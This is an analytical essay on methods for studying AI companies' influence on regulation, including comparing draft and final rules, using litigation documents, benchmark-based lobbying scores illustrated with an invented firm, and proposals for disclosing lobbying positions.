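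Companies can use safety research to argue about regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) build on legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that technology can help a company avoid or change a law. They point out that companies describe tests of their models as rigorous enough to decide when stronger safeguards are needed, while telling lawmakers that the science of testing is too "nascent" for detailed rules. The first claim makes a voluntary safety framework look dependable, and the second delays a binding one.

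The two claims can both be true, because a test can be good enough for one company to use cautiously but too immature to write into a law that is hard to amend. Anthropic used this argument about immaturity against parts of SB 1047 but still proposed a binding rule, liability for catastrophes.

Yew and Judge use examples to show that safety language can be used against regulation, but they don't measure how often this happens or whether it works. They also don't claim that the safety techniques are ineffective or that companies adopt them in bad faith.

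### Comparing requests with results

To get closer to cause, researchers can compare what a company asked for with what the government adopted. Dinesh does this for seven companies and the final AI Action Plan in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University. Some of the matches are very specific, which makes them much better evidence of influence than a shared enthusiasm for innovation. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres and faster approval under one section of the Clean Water Act, and the plan took up both ideas. OpenAI asked for exemptions from environmental review, and the plan included some.

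Dinesh argues that the matches can't be coincidence because agencies must consider the comments they receive. But an agency can consider a comment without adopting it, and the law requires agencies to consider comments only on binding rules, not on a plan like this one. Trump had also ordered the removal of barriers to AI development before anyone commented, so the companies may have supplied the details of a policy he already wanted.

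Two of the paper's other examples show how easily this method can go wrong. Dinesh credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, arguing that no other leading AI company discussed them. But Carvão and colleagues quote OpenAI's submission discussing them, and found that IBM and the internet company Cloudflare had argued for them too. Dinesh also treats the plan's tougher enforcement of chip export controls as a defeat for industry, because Google, OpenAI and Meta had wanted looser rules. But Anthropic had asked for tighter ones, so a researcher who treats the industry as a single lobby would miss that one company got what it wanted.

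The EU's exemption for open-source software is another partial match between what a company requested and what became law. Google asked in 2021 for the AI Act to leave such software out, and Yew and Judge report that lawmakers granted the exemption. But the final text still covers open-source systems if their use is high-risk, banned or subject to certain transparency duties.

Researchers who study other kinds of regulation have more data. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, compared the proposed and final versions of rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency, one duty at a time. They used a language model to match 70,075 public comments to the duties they addressed. The agency revised 69.0% of the duties that at least five commenters addressed and 51.5% of the others.

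That gap doesn't show that the comments caused the revisions. Suppose an agency writes one controversial rule and one quiet rule, each with 100 duties. It ignores every comment, but revises 80% of the duties in the controversial rule and 40% in the quiet one.

| | Duties with many comments | Duties with few comments |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial rule | 72 of 90 revised | 8 of 10 revised |
| Quiet rule | 4 of 10 revised | 36 of 90 revised |
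| Both together | 76% revised | 44% revised |

The agency was 32 percentage points more likely to revise duties that drew comments, but this doesn't show that comments caused the revisions, because people comment more on controversial rules, which the agency also revises more. To account for this, Fan and Yao also compared duties within the same rule, and found a smaller difference that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also found that the agency revised duties at similar rates whether commenters supported or opposed them, and that most of the revised duties had drawn no comments.

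They also tested whether text-similarity software could separate real changes from mere rewording. It could not do so reliably, so someone has to read the clauses. For example, if a legislature replaces "within 72 hours" with "within 15 days" in an AI bill, almost every word of the clause stays the same, but developers get five times as long to report an incident. A lawyer's rewrite might change half the words without changing any of the duties.

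Even an agency's own statement that it listened to comments is weak evidence that they influenced the rule. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, as summarised by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often cite comments to protect a rule in court.

Comparing successive drafts usually gives better evidence than comparing only the first and last, because it narrows down when a change happened. Researchers can then ask who met the drafters in that period and what each party wanted. The case for influence is strongest when only one company made a request, its unusual wording appears in the next draft, and an official explains why it was added. Researchers should also count the requests that failed. If lawmakers accepted 6 of a company's 10 requests and 6 of 10 from campaigners,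 the company got no special treatment, although a list of its six successes could look like capture.

The committee analysis of SB 53 comes close to this standard because it identifies the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents, but not which opponent each change was meant to satisfy.

### Documents from lawsuits

Internal documents can show what a company hoped to achieve, which drafts and public comments rarely do. The best-known collection comes from the tobacco industry. Lawsuits in the 1990s and a 1998 settlement with most US states forced cigarette companies to release millions of pages. In one internal presentation, Philip Morris explained that it wanted state laws to override local smoking rules because it was stronger in state legislatures than in towns. A company can publicly defend this kind of preemption as a way to avoid a patchwork of different rules, and a document like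 this one shows whether it has another reason.

Such documents have their own bias, because lawyers look for the worst ones, and a company that expects a lawsuit may stop writing things down. They are also better evidence of intentions than of results, since an executive who boasts of weakening a bill may be exaggerating to impress a boss.

Nobody has a comparable archive on AI companies' lobbying. The documents that campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests in Europe are the nearest equivalent, but they contain only what companies sent to officials, not what executives told each other.

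### Scoring a company against a benchmark

InfluenceMap, a research group based in London, grades companies on their climate lobbying. Its analysts list policy questions, such as whether a company supports a carbon price, and collect evidence on each from sources like consultation responses and executives' speeches. They score the evidence from +2 for strong support to −2 for strong opposition, using a benchmark that draws on the work of the UN's climate science panel and the goals of the Paris Agreement. They weight the scores and convert them to a scale from 0 to 100.

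InfluenceMap also scores the company's trade associations and uses both results to grade the company from A+ to F. It separately measures how actively the company lobbies, so readers can distinguish a company that rarely lobbies from one that is committed.

A simplified version for AI could compare five positions taken by an invented developer, Alder AI, with two benchmarks. The first benchmark is support for binding checks on frontier models, with states free to go further than Congress. The second is support for a single national law that requires disclosure and little else.

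| Alder AI's position | Strict safety benchmark | Light national benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Supports published safety plans | +1 | +2 |
| Supports yearly independent audits | +2 | −1 |
| Wants 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | −1 | +1 |
| Wants Congress to override state AI laws | −2 | +2 |
| Opposes a government power to block models | −2 | +2 |
| Average | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Score out of 100 | 40 | 80 |

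The score is 50 plus 25 times the average, so a company that scored +2 on everything would get 100. Alder AI gets 40 on the first benchmark and 80 on the second, though its conduct is the same.

The score also depends on how analysts weight each issue. If those using the strict benchmark think audits are three times as important as anything else, Alder AI's score rises from 40 to 57. Access to private documents can also change the score. Suppose the company emailed a senator asking him to drop the audits it supports in public. If the email stays secret, the company's total with equal weights remains 40. If the email leaks and the analysts average the public +2 with a private −2, its score on audits falls to 0 and its total falls to 30.

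Climate analysts can measure companies against a goal for limiting global warming that almost every government has agreed to, but AI has no equivalent. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on risks but doesn't recommend particular policies. Anyone scoring AI companies should therefore publish results for several benchmarks and let readers choose among them. The scores would still measure what a company pushed for, not whether it succeeded.

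### Holding companies to their own commitments

Researchers can avoid choosing a benchmark for a company by using the company's own commitments. In *CSR Needs CPR* (2018), Thomas Lyon and colleagues argue that ratings of corporate social responsibility should also cover a company's politics. A carmaker could earn praise for cutting emissions from its factories while lobbying against fuel standards that would cut far more. They want companies to be as open about their political activity as many are about their environmental work, and rating services to demand that information. Under this standard of corporate political responsibility, a company should disclose its politics and make them match its stated commitments.

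The standard suits AI companies well because several have made unusually large promises. If a company says it exists to make AI safe for humanity, it is fair to ask whether its lobbying does the same. But the standard is easier to meet for companies that promise less. Meta's mission doesn't mention AI risk, so Meta could oppose a safety law without contradicting its mission. A company could also meet the standard by weakening its mission instead of changing its politics, so the public should want more than a match between words and actions.

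Disclosure is the more practical of the two. AI companies already file federal lobbying reports and sometimes publish letters on bills, but the reports omit the companies' positions. Google, Meta and Microsoft have also published lists of trade associations they belong to. The table shows what further disclosure could add.

| Disclosure | What outsiders can see now | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
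| Position on each bill | Voluntary letters and endorsements | Where Google, Meta and xAI stand on the FRONTIER Act |
| Requested amendments | Some letters, and documents that leak or that officials release | Who asked California to remove contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections |
| Trade association dues | Some lists of members, but rarely what each one pays | How much a company contributes to campaigns it doesn't publicly join |
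| Gifts to political nonprofits | Whatever the donor or the nonprofit announces | Whether other AI companies fund either election network |

Positions on bills would be the easiest information to add to federal lobbying reports. Colorado and Iowa already require lobbyists to declare whether they support or oppose a bill, so Congress could add a similar field to the federal form. OpenAI's reports would then be much more informative, if the company also had to name the bills.

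Requested amendments would reveal more, because a company can honestly say that it supports a bill while asking for changes that would severely weaken it. If companies had to publish every request 30 days after the final vote, voters would learn what they had asked for, and the companies could still negotiate privately. Companies may object that publication would make negotiation harder, since nobody likes to propose a compromise in public, but the delay would meet most of that objection.

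If a company's dues make up a tenth of a trade association's income and the association spends $5 million fighting an audit law, the company has in effect contributed $500,000 to the campaign, even if it argued against the campaign inside the association. The company should therefore have to say where it disagrees with the association, as some oil companies have done on climate policy. Shell reviewed its trade associations in 2019 and left one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, because they disagreed on that issue. An AI company that supports audits could publish the same kind of review of TechNet or the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

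When disclosure is voluntary, the most open company gives its critics the most material. Anthropic's detailed letter on SB 1047 makes it easy to list the ways it tried to weaken the bill, while nobody can do the same for what OpenAI told Wiener's staff in private. A law requiring every company to disclose would remove this penalty for openness.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to limit industry influence. One thought making officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Their doubts are reasonable, because a company can comply with every rule and still have far more money and staff than its critics. Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise inside government and research funding that doesn't come from industry, so that officials can get advice from people outside the companies.

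Company disclosure is also incomplete, because a list of requests shows what a company wanted, but only the lawmakers know why they agreed. Legislatures could publish a short note with each adopted amendment, naming who proposed it and giving the reason for adopting it. Such notes would have filled the gap in the committee analysis of SB 53.
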